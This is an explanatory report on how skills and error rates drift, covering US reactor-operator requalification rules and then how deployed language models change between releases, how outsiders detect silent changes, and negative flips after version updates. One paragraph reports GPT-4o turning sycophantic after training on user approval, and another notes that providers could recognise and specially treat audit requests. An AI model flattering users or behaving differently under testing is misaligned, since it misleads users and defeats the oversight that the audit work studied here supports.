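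Years since qualification can be an especially poor guide to skill. Tatel gives the example of someone who learns to ride a motorcycle at 25, stops at 30 and starts again on retiring. By then the rider has held a licence for decades but has ridden for only five years, all of them long ago, and riders who take a break perform worse than those who ride consistently. A reactor operator with twenty years' experience is in a better position because he works with the plant every week and practises routine skills constantly. But he may never have dealt with a real loss of coolant, and his ability to do so depends on when he last practised it on a simulator.

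People with thousands of hours of practice may forget skills more slowly than studies of decay suggest. As the Australian review points out, most of those studies use novices or recent graduates. For a rare task, though, the date of an operator's last drill is often a better guide to their skill than their length of service.

### The rules for reactor operators

American rules for reactor operators rely heavily on such dates. Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs operators' licences. Under *Subpart F—Licenses*, as published on the government's eCFR website on 6 August 2026, a licence covers one facility and lasts six years, but ends early if the operator leaves the company that runs the plant.

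To stay active, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, roughly a ninth of a full-time quarter. Before an operator who falls short can return to the controls, a plant representative must certify that the operator's qualifications are current and that he or she has worked at least 40 hours of shift duties under the direction of a licensed operator, in the position he or she will fill. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the required procedures for handing over between shifts. Operators at small research reactors need four hours a quarter to stay active and six hours under direction to return.

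The shift requirement keeps operators familiar with the plant, but most shifts are uneventful, so requalification covers emergencies. Every operator must complete a requalification programme lasting no more than 24 months, and the plant must start the next one promptly when it ends. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test, in which they show that they understand and can perform a broad sample of the required actions. The NRC treats the written examination as due every two years. Over a six-year licence, an operator therefore completes at least three programmes, including three written examinations and six operating tests.

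The rules also list 27 exercises for the training programme. Operators must do 12 of these every year, including starting up and shutting down the reactor, and responding to a loss of coolant, electrical power or feedwater. They must do the other 15 every two years, including a loss of shutdown cooling, a control rod in the wrong position and a break in the main steam line. Operators can use a simulator for exercises they cannot do at the plant. The programme must also include regular lectures and scheduled reviews of all abnormal and emergency procedures.

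Plants can instead use a training programme based on a "systems approach to training", if the NRC approves it. In this approach, trainers analyse the job to decide what operators should learn and how to test them. Such a programme can replace the prescribed lectures, exercises and evaluations, so not every plant has to follow the list of 27. The 24-month limit, the written examination and the annual operating test still apply.

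Operators who perform poorly may have to retrain sooner. If an operator fails the examination or the operating test, the NRC may require more training, and evidence of its completion, before the operator returns to duty. The prescribed programme must also offer accelerated requalification to anyone whose evaluations clearly show the need. When an operator applies to renew a licence, the NRC considers the operator's record, including any violations.

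The plants now give most requalification examinations, and the NRC inspects their programmes. Until 11 March 1994, operators also had to pass an examination that the NRC conducted, and the NRC can still administer one. The inspections matter because a plant has an interest in seeing its own operators pass. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-24* (1995), which explains the change, warned plants about weaknesses that inspectors had found in requalification programmes.

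These rules may soon change. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) listed Part 55 among the regulations under revision. *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* (Goldberg, 2026) reported that the agency announced a proposed broad overhaul of its reactor rules on 11 September 2026. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026), the proposal would add flexibility in licensing control room staff, and the public will have 30 days to comment after the official notice appears. The current requirements stay in force until the NRC adopts a final rule.

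### Elapsed time and sudden change

Most of these requirements recur at fixed intervals of a quarter, a year, two years or six years. Fixed intervals suit skills that fade gradually, such as handling a loss of coolant, because there is no clear date when an operator loses them. Regular tests eventually catch the decline, and the training that follows repairs it.

The decay research suggests that the time between drills strongly affects error rates. Suppose a crew's error rate is 0.02 just after a drill and would be 0.10 without training, and the crew loses half its gain in 6.5 months at a steady rate. If it drills once a year, its error rate climbs to 0.094 just before the next drill and averages 0.057 over the year. If it drills every six months, the peak is 0.057 and the average is 0.038. An emergency can come at any time, so the average is the better figure for a risk calculation, and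 the second drill cuts it by a third. Real crews probably do better on either schedule because they have lectures, procedure reviews and related exercises between drills.

However, two operators on the same annual schedule may forget at quite different speeds. The 40-hour minimum for returning is also the same for an operator who missed one quarter and one who missed four, although the research would predict a much larger loss of skill for the second. In practice, the second operator must also have kept up with requalification, which limits the difference. Still, uniform rules are easy to follow and inspect, and a regulator would struggle to justify a separate interval for each person on the present evidence.

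The date of a crew's last test is a less useful guide to its skill when the plant has changed since. A crew might pass its annual operating test in January on a control panel that engineers replace in March, and the next test could be ten months away. The prescribed requalification programme requires every operator to know about changes to the plant's design, procedures and licence. But the requalification rule does not set a separate examination for each change, so the protection depends on how well the plant trains its crews before they use the new equipment.

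An experienced operator who knows about a change may still have to unlearn an old habit, a problem that HEART rates separately. Slow forgetting is normally an advantage, but here it preserves the old habit. The operator may explain the new arrangement perfectly in a written examination and still turn a switch the old way during an alarm, so a test on the new panel, under time pressure, would be a better check.

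An operator who moves to another plant faces a stricter requirement, because the old licence does not carry over. The NRC can waive some or all of the examination for an experienced applicant. CustomsMobile's *Waiver of examination and test requirements* reproduces the rule, under which the applicant must have had extensive operating experience at a comparable facility within the previous two years, worked competently and safely, and learned the new plant's procedures, and must be qualified to run it.

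## What can change in a deployed model between releases

Unlike a human operator, a language model with fixed weights doesn't forget between tests or learn from its mistakes. If it treats "u/s" (unserviceable) in a maintenance report as harmless one day, it will tend to do the same the next, until someone changes part of the system. An engineer can add a note to the model's instructions in a minute, and a provider can alter the software that serves the model without telling anyone, so a deployed system's error rate can rise or fall between releases even if the weights stay the same.

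### What fixed weights guarantee

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token that could come next, the weights produce a score, *z*, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*i*) = e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup> / (e<sup>*z*<sub>1</sub>/*T*</sup> + e<sup>*z*<sub>2</sub>/*T*</sup> + …)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose "urgent" has a score of 2, "routine" has a score of 1, and no other token has a realistic chance. At a temperature of 1 the model picks "urgent" 73 per cent of the time. At 0.1 it picks "urgent" almost always.

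A model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same input. Its scores for the possible next tokens, which in principle depend only on the weights and the input, also vary slightly in practice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that servers process requests in groups, that the other requests in a group slightly affect the arithmetic, and that successive requests may go to different machines. When the researchers repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks, the probabilities of the next token fluctuated around a steady average.

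A model that passes a task once may fail the same task next time. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) already accounts for this because it averages over attempts as well as tasks.

### Counterparts of experience

People can get a deployed system to take account of past mistakes in several ways, which differ in how long the effect lasts and whom it reaches.

| What changes | How long the effect lasts | Whom it reaches |
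|---|---|---|
| A correction during a conversation | Until the conversation ends | That conversation |
| Stored memory | Until someone edits or deletes it | The user or team that owns the memory |
| Notes and examples in the standing instructions | Until someone rewrites them | Every request that uses those instructions |
| Documents the system can search | As long as they stay in the collection | Requests for which the search finds them |
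| Weights retrained on user feedback | Until the next update | Everyone who uses the model |

A correction works within a conversation because the software feeds the earlier messages back to the model with each new one. If an engineer writes that "u/s" means unserviceable, that sentence becomes part of the input for every later response in the session. Developers call this in-context learning. One sentence may be enough, which is faster than most human learning, but the correction does not carry over to the next conversation. Long conversations can also make answers worse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists the loss of quality with longer inputs among the ways a deployed model can drift.

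Stored memory carries corrections from one conversation to the next. The software saves notes about a user or a project and inserts the relevant ones into later inputs. This is closer to an operator's logbook than to practice. People who stop practising lose about half of their gain in accuracy in six or seven months, whereas a saved note does not change. Wrong notes therefore persist too, and good ones help only if the software inserts them at the right moment. Memory also makes it harder to pool records from different sites. Once each site has built up its own notes, the sites no longer run the same system, so a low error rate at one is weaker evidence about the others.

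Many organisations add corrections and worked examples to a model's standing instructions, so that every request gets them. But a sensible new rule can damage unrelated work. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested two small models on three types of task, with 30 cases of each. Stricter instructions about the form of the output helped both models extract data. But when Commey added generic rules to the user's message, one model went from passing 26 of 30 cases to passing 9 on a task that required answers with citations from supplied documents. The test was small, but a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the model's weights were the same throughout.

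A similar thing could happen with the maintenance reports. Suppose a note about "u/s" fixes one of the three errors the model makes in every 1,000 reports, but also makes it flag 1 in 200 routine reports that it used to leave alone. The error rate rises from 0.3 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. The engineer who wrote the note sees that the model now handles "u/s" correctly and may never check the other reports.

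Some systems search a collection of documents before the model answers and add the passages they find to the input. These documents serve the same purpose as the procedures in a control room. If a manager replaces an outdated procedure, the model's answers can change the same day, whereas a human operator may first have to unlearn an old habit. But the search may miss the new procedure, and the model may mishandle a passage it does receive, as in Commey's test.

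Retraining on users' reactions comes closest to experience, because past conversations then affect the model itself, but it can also teach the model to behave worse. In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, had become unusually agreeable. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) recounts the episode. OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to short-term signs of user approval, and reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o before, during and after the update. A maintenance product trained on approval might likewise learn to flag fewer reports, because engineers dislike wasted trips. Operators are better protected against this, because an instructor who knows the right response scores their drills.

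Any provider that hosts its own model could make such updates often. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, among the changes that providers can make to a live system without notice. It also cites earlier research on models that learn from data gathered after release. Even then, the provider usually collects the reactions, trains on them and deploys the new weights to all users, so the model does not learn as it works.

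### Changes a customer may not see

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes between replacing the model behind an unchanged name and changing only how the provider delivers it. A replacement is a version update even if the provider doesn't announce it. A change in delivery can also alter the model's answers.

Providers often put their own instructions before the customer's, and editing the provider's instructions changes the model's behaviour for every user. Chauvin and colleagues' study of token probabilities mentions three incidents in 2025 in which modified instructions reached users of Grok, xAI's model, on the social network X. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

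Providers also choose how precisely to store and calculate with the weights. Reducing the precision, known as quantisation, makes a model cheaper to run but slightly alters its scores. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit of 31 commercial services that offered Llama, Meta's family of openly published models. The outputs of 11 services did not match those of the published weights.

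Filters that check requests or responses for misuse can change too. A stricter filter might block a maintenance report that describes an explosive gas leak, which would be a serious failure even though the model would have flagged the leak. Finally, routing software decides which server, and sometimes which model, handles each request. None of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined discloses that choice in its responses.

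The same review found that all nine offer identifiers with dates or other version labels, but only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. None publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety evaluations.

OpenAI has returned a code with each response that identifies the configuration of its servers, which gives a partial clue to changes between releases. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request 69,600 times between March and May 2026, using six OpenAI model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and even for dated snapshots no single code accounted for more than 18.8 per cent of responses. OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated.

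These codes show that configurations change constantly, but they are poor evidence that answers change. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 19 OpenAI endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) in 2025 and found no shift in token probabilities large enough to flag. One of them, the GPT-4o snapshot of August 2024, was also in the 2026 survey, where it returned 129 codes. The two studies covered different months, so the comparison is not conclusive, but many configuration changes probably make little difference to users.

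### Claude in August and September 2025

Some changes between releases affect the quality of a model's responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure faults that made Claude's responses worse for several weeks.

On 5 August, Anthropic's software began misrouting about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming feature that would let the model process up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the software misrouted 16 per cent of requests. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

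On 25 August a faulty configuration on another group of servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Answers to English questions might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

The hardest fault to trace involved numerical precision. To avoid producing nonsense, serving software normally considers only the more probable tokens. Anthropic's software did part of this calculation with 16-bit numbers and part with 32-bit numbers, so the two parts could give different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable one. Anthropic had added a workaround for one such case in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed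 the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

The workaround had been hiding a different fault, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and batch sizes, so the same request could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after seeing users' reports, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault in that model. It also switched to the exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

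Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its usual checks, which included benchmarks, safety evaluations and releases to small groups first, had all missed the faults. Anthropic said that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that the faults were harder to notice because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. Because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

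A customer would have struggled to notice as well. Suppose the maintenance system normally fails on 0.3 per cent of reports, and that a misrouted request fails 10 per cent of the time (an invented figure). The error rates at the two stages of the routing fault would be

0.992 × 0.003 + 0.008 × 0.1 = 0.0038

0.84 × 0.003 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.0185

The customer would have to check roughly 40,000 reports to have a good chance of detecting the first rise, but only a few hundred to detect the second. Follow-up requests tended to stay on the wrong server, so some customers would have seen no faults and others far more than the average. In human reliability terms, this was the same operator working under worse conditions.

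Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, but the rollout did not finish on its own service and Google's cloud platform until 16 September, or on Amazon's until 18 September. On 12 September, Anthropic's public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that the company had deployed mitigations for every problem and saw no ongoing issues. Few requests were at risk on the two outside platforms, but customers could not have learned from the notice exactly when the old error rate applied again. Anthropic has since promised to use more sensitive evaluations and to run them continuously on the live service. It also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

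### ChatGPT in 2023

Worries about unannounced changes were already common by then, partly because of a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks in March and June 2023 and found large differences between the two months. In the best-known result, which Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) repeat in *Test Before You Deploy*, the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

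Chishti and colleagues say that this happened without a version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that the study explicitly compared different versions. It is therefore better evidence about version updates than about drift in one set of weights, although a customer who used an alias could have experienced the same change without warning.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, raised a different objection in 2023, arguing that the study had mistaken changed behaviour for lost capability. Capability is what a model can do with suitable instructions, while behaviour is what it does with the instructions it gets. The June version of GPT-4 tended to wrap its code in formatting marks, which help a chat window display it neatly, and the study counted that code as a failure whether or not it worked. The mathematics test asked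 whether numbers were prime, and all of them were. The March version nearly always answered yes and the June version nearly always answered no, so the change in behaviour looked like a large loss of capability.

The objection is a good one, but an error rate measures behaviour. If a company's software runs the model's code automatically, the formatting marks cause real failures and raise the company's error rate. The company can fix this with one extra line of code that strips out the marks, whereas a real loss of ability might force it to change models.

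Researchers have since found changes in behaviour under other model names. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### How an outsider detects a change

Two answers from the same model can differ by chance, so an outsider looking for a change first needs to know how much difference is normal. When the researchers in the 2023 study repeated their questions to the same version, the answers differed 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7.0 per cent in the other. In tests by Chishti and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change in the infrastructure.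 But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and some prompts passed on one run and failed on another anyway, so chance could explain the result.

The more careful methods collect a reference sample, send the same prompts later, and ask whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Some providers return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the text, and these are more informative than the text alone. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities. They averaged them for each token over ten requests, and compared the averages from two dates:

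*S* = (|*a*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>| + |*a*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*a<sub>n</sub>* − *b<sub>n</sub>*|) / *n*

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the averages for token *i* on the earlier and later dates. To find out how large *S* can be by chance, they mixed the two sets of responses, split them at random many times and recalculated *S* for each split. If hardly any random split gives an *S* as large as the original, something has probably changed.

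They tested the method on 290 deliberately altered copies of five openly available models, where its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.915. AUC is the probability that a check on a changed model gives a larger *S* than a check on an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Outsiders can rarely confirm such findings. Of the providers they contacted, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said that it makes changes regularly.

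Only 23 per cent of reachable endpoints returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a method that needs only the output text. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

Two tied tokens each have a probability of one half at any temperature. If a tiny change in the weights raises one token's score by 0.01, its probability rises to only 50.25 per cent at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995 per cent at 0.001. Prompts that produce such ties are easy to find. The researchers sent short random prompts three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one on 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints they searched.

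The test used 50 reference samples for each of five border inputs, and each later check used three samples of each, or 15 single-token requests. In an ideal case, the model starts out equally likely to give either of two tokens for each input. If the model has not changed, the three samples for one input will all agree a quarter of the time, and this will happen for all five inputs at once only (1/4)<sup>5</sup> of the time, or about once in 1,000 checks. If a change has broken all five ties, the samples will agree for all five inputs in every check.

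In tests on altered copies of nine small open models, the method detected changes with an AUC of 0.9, against 0.61 for the best rival that also used only text at a similar cost. The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only shifts that lasted at least four days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected the name of one Mistral model to another.

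An AUC is not a detection rate, because the share of changes a user catches also depends on how many false alarms the user accepts. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does give a detection rate, for the case in which a provider secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor needs the weights of the model the provider claims to serve, and scores each response by how surprising it would be as that model's output:

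*z* = Σ(*s<sub>t</sub>* − *H<sub>t</sub>*) / √(Σ*σ<sub>t</sub>*<sup>2</sup>)

For each token *t* in the response, *s<sub>t</sub>* is the surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), and *H<sub>t</sub>* and *σ<sub>t</sub>*<sup>2</sup> are the mean and variance of the surprise the claimed model would produce at that point. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The method therefore finds the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero, then counts the responses that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more than the genuine model would produce under a range of ordinary settings.

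When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent across 26 endpoints that the researchers judged honest. However, in one setting the method never detected the claimed model's predecessor, even with 400 requests, and an older version is one of the most likely substitutes. Outsiders also cannot use the method on models whose weights are secret, such as Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol.

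An outsider can check a closed model by comparing the service with a copy from a trusted source. Bruckner asks both for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, because models differ in which answers they give most often. With about 120 requests, the check rejects a genuine model 10.6 per cent of the time and accepts a different one equally often. An auditor who ran it every month would wrongly accuse an honest provider about once a year, so a failed check should lead to a second one.

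None of these methods would reliably have caught the early stage of Claude's routing fault. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, independently of one another, a border-input check of 15 requests has an 11 per cent chance of including even one of them, and one odd answer would hardly move the average. Providers could also recognise test requests and treat them differently. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that providers run models on secure hardware that signs each response with proof of the exact configuration, but this would require providers to cooperate and would need infrastructure that does not yet exist at commercial scale.

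An alarm also doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. A provider may have fixed a fault, or changed some arithmetic in a way that doesn't affect maintenance reports. Cheap monitoring is most useful for deciding when to run a more expensive test on the customer's own tasks.

### When the tasks or the world change

The tasks can change too, as in the earlier example of the depot with more handwritten reports. *Evaluation Blindness* treats a shift in the inputs and a provider's silent update as separate causes of drift, and warns that monitoring for software errors will not reveal the shift because the system keeps returning answers.

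Suppose the company in the maintenance example installs a new make of pump, whose reports use unfamiliar fault codes. If these reports make up 5 per cent of the total and the model fails on a fifth of them, the pfd rises from 0.0029 to

0.95 × 0.0029 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0128

which is more than four times as high. A company can watch for this by tracking the mix of incoming reports. If the mix shifts between familiar types, it can recalculate the pfd from the failure rates it has already measured. The new pump has no measured failure rate, so the company must test a sample of its reports first.

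Inputs that contain private information can be difficult to track. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that compares structured descriptions of users' requests instead of the requests themselves. Its developers have used it in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The right answer can change even when the reports look the same. If a manufacturer discovers that a slight leak around a certain valve often comes before a rupture, reports of slight leaks become urgent. A supervisor can tell the operators at the start of the next shift, but the model will keep treating those reports as routine until someone changes its instructions or adds the warning to its documents. Neither input monitoring nor a border-input check would detect the problem, because the reports and the model's answers to them haven't changed.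 To find the failures, the company would need engineers who know about the warning to review a sample of the model's recent decisions.

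## What changes when a new version replaces an old one

When a provider releases a new model, it usually publishes average scores higher than the old model's. But the average can rise even if the new model fails at some tasks the old one did correctly, as long as it gains more tasks than it loses. Those losses matter most to an organisation that already relies on the old version for particular work.

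### Negative flips

A negative flip is a task that the old version did correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose a company tries both versions of a model on the same 2,000 maintenance reports and gets these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,770 | 30 | 1,800 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
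| Total | 1,820 | 180 | 2,000 |

The new version correctly handles 50 reports that the old version got wrong, but fails on 30 of the 1,800 (1.7 per cent) that the old version got right. Overall, accuracy rises from 90 to 91 per cent.

Researchers call this kind of figure the negative flip rate, but they calculate it in different ways. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, an early study of the problem in image recognition, divided the flips by all the tasks, which gives 30 / 2,000, or 1.5 per cent. The two figures are close here because the old version was usually right. If it had got only 100 of the 2,000 reports right and the update had got 50 of those wrong, the rate would be 2.5 per cent of all the reports but 50 per cent of those the old version got right.

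Yan and colleagues also compare the flips with the number that chance would produce if the two versions' failures had nothing to do with each other. In the example, the old version is right 90 per cent of the time and the new one is wrong 9 per cent of the time, so chance alone would produce

0.90 × 0.09 × 2,000 = 162

negative flips. The actual number is 30, or 19 per cent of that, because both versions tend to fail on the same difficult reports.

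Flips happen even when an update brings no improvement. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right 78.3 per cent of the time, but on 10.4 per cent of the images one was right and the other wrong. Replacing one with the other would therefore cause negative flips on about 5.2 per cent of images and positive flips on as many.

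New failures can do more harm than old ones because people often arrange their checks around the failures they know. Suppose the company's reviewers have learned where the old version goes wrong and catch four-fifths of its 200 failures, so 40 get through. After the update, they catch four-fifths of the 150 failures that the two versions share, so 30 get through. If they catch none of the 30 new failures, which are in reports they had learned to trust, 60 get through. The model has become more accurate, but the number of failures that reach the engineers has risen by half.

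### Flips in small open-weight models

Sheng and Lu (2026) give the fullest recent count of flips in language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Each model had 7 to 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

The six benchmarks cover multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). Each model attempted each task once, at a temperature of 0, so it always chose the most probable next token. The table gives the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong, with the counts in brackets.

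| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29% (365 of 1,245) | 29% (277 of 951) | 28% (234 of 826) | 27% (274 of 999) | 25% (217 of 880) |
| GPQA | 41% (61 of 147) | 29% (40 of 136) | 30% (38 of 126) | 45% (61 of 136) | 47% (60 of 127) |
| GSM8K | 3% (31 of 1,196) | 8% (85 of 1,047) | 24% (132 of 559) | 4% (45 of 1,075) | 5% (32 of 657) |
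| MATH | 5% (180 of 3,437) | 20% (228 of 1,139) | 55% (248 of 449) | 6% (152 of 2,510) | 18% (115 of 650) |
| HumanEval | 12% (15 of 125) | 20% (17 of 86) | 23% (10 of 43) | 10% (12 of 115) | 25% (17 of 67) |
| MBPP | 14% (40 of 296) | 10% (26 of 257) | 14% (17 of 121) | 12% (29 of 248) | 13% (24 of 186) |

All five updates raised average accuracy across the three kinds of task, by between 4 and 20 percentage points. Yet the new versions failed on 3,082 (16 per cent) of the 19,836 tasks that their predecessors had done correctly. In the most extreme case, Mistral's update raised accuracy on MATH by 1.8 points, but the new version failed on more than half of the problems the old version had solved.

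The models' accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so many of the old version's correct answers there were probably lucky, and a new version that guesses differently hasn't lost any ability. Flips on GSM8K are more worrying for users because the old versions answered most of its questions correctly. The HumanEval counts are so small that two or three programs would noticeably change the percentages.

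Sheng and Lu also tested the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 but treated it separately. The new model was on average 29 points more accurate, and the old one had so few correct answers to lose that the estimates were less precise.

### Predicting which tasks will flip

A company could manage flips more easily if it knew in advance which tasks were at risk. These might be the tasks the old version barely got right. Sheng and Lu tested this idea by measuring the old version's confidence in each correct answer. For a multiple-choice question, confidence is the probability the model gives to its chosen option. For longer answers, it is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote.

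They scored the guess by its AUC, the probability that the old version was less confident in its answer to a randomly chosen flip than to a randomly chosen task the new version kept. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Across the five updates, the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, but between 0.44 and 0.70 on the two programming benchmarks. The old version's confidence was therefore a fair predictor of flips on multiple-choice questions but often useless for code.

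Sheng and Lu hypothesize that this is because a multiple-choice answer depends on a single decision, whereas an error in any line can make a fluent program fail. Their experiments don't test this.

The new version's confidence was a better guide, scoring between 0.82 and 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. But those scores cover only questions the old version got right, and a company processing fresh reports doesn't know which those are. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because the new version is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong. On harder mathematics and code, it sometimes helped to compare the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the new version's answer. No measure was best for every task or update, and combining them rarely helped.

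Sheng and Lu then tried using these signals to send the riskiest tenth of tasks back to the old version. They give three examples:

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired by comparing versions | Flips repaired by new version's confidence | Change in accuracy from comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 12 of 45 | 18 of 45 | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 8 of 26 | 4 of 26 | 0 |
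| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 5 of 17 | 0 of 17 | +1.8 points |

Only the last case showed a clear gain, and on a benchmark of 164 problems it amounts to about three programs. Sending a task back to the old version also undoes any improvement on it. In the maintenance example, sending back a random tenth of the reports would repair about 3 of the 30 losses and undo about 5 of the 50 gains. To be worth using, a signal has to flag losses at a much higher rate than gains. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company choosing one in advance would probably do worse. It would also have to keep paying to run the old version.

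### The same update with different instructions

Small open-weight models fail far more often on these benchmarks than leading commercial ones, so their flip rates may not apply to the models most companies use. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, October 2026) includes 15 versions of commercial models from Google and OpenAI and eight open-weight ones. The commercial models are from the smaller, cheaper lines (Flash, Flash Lite, Mini and Nano), which companies often use for large volumes of repeated work.

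The models graded from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query. Human assessors had already graded the same passages, so Yu and colleagues could count how often each model gave exactly the same grade. They used two sets of instructions, and with each set they changed only the model. UMBRELA asks for a grade directly. EXAM has the model rate how well the passage answers each of several questions about the query, then converts the ratings into a grade. The earliest model in each family wrote the questions, and the later versions used the same ones.

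The table gives the percentage of exact matches on the 2019 set of queries for some of the updates.

| Update | UMBRELA | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8 to 35.6 | 39.0 to 45.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 42.7 to 47.6 | 44.8 to 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0 to 46.7 | 52.6 to 52.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 3 8B | 58.1 to 42.8 | 47.9 to 15.2 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0 to 35.9 | 14.1 to 31.1 |

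Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered the score with UMBRELA by 20 points and raised the score with EXAM by 6. A company that read only the average scores in a release announcement could not have predicted both results. Newer versions sometimes recovered what an earlier update had lost. For example, Qwen's score with EXAM fell to 15.2 per cent and then rose to 56.4 per cent with Qwen 3.5.

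Yu and colleagues also counted the individual grades that changed from right to wrong. For the change from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini with UMBRELA, they report a loss of 28.0 per cent, which they describe as a share of the old model's correct judgements. That description doesn't fit their accuracy figures. GPT-4o Mini was right on 56 to 60 per cent of the pairs, depending on the year, so losing 28 per cent of its correct judgements would lower accuracy by at most 17 points. Accuracy fell by 20 to 22 points. The figure makes sense as a share of all the pairs, in which case GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the pairs that GPT-4o Mini got right.

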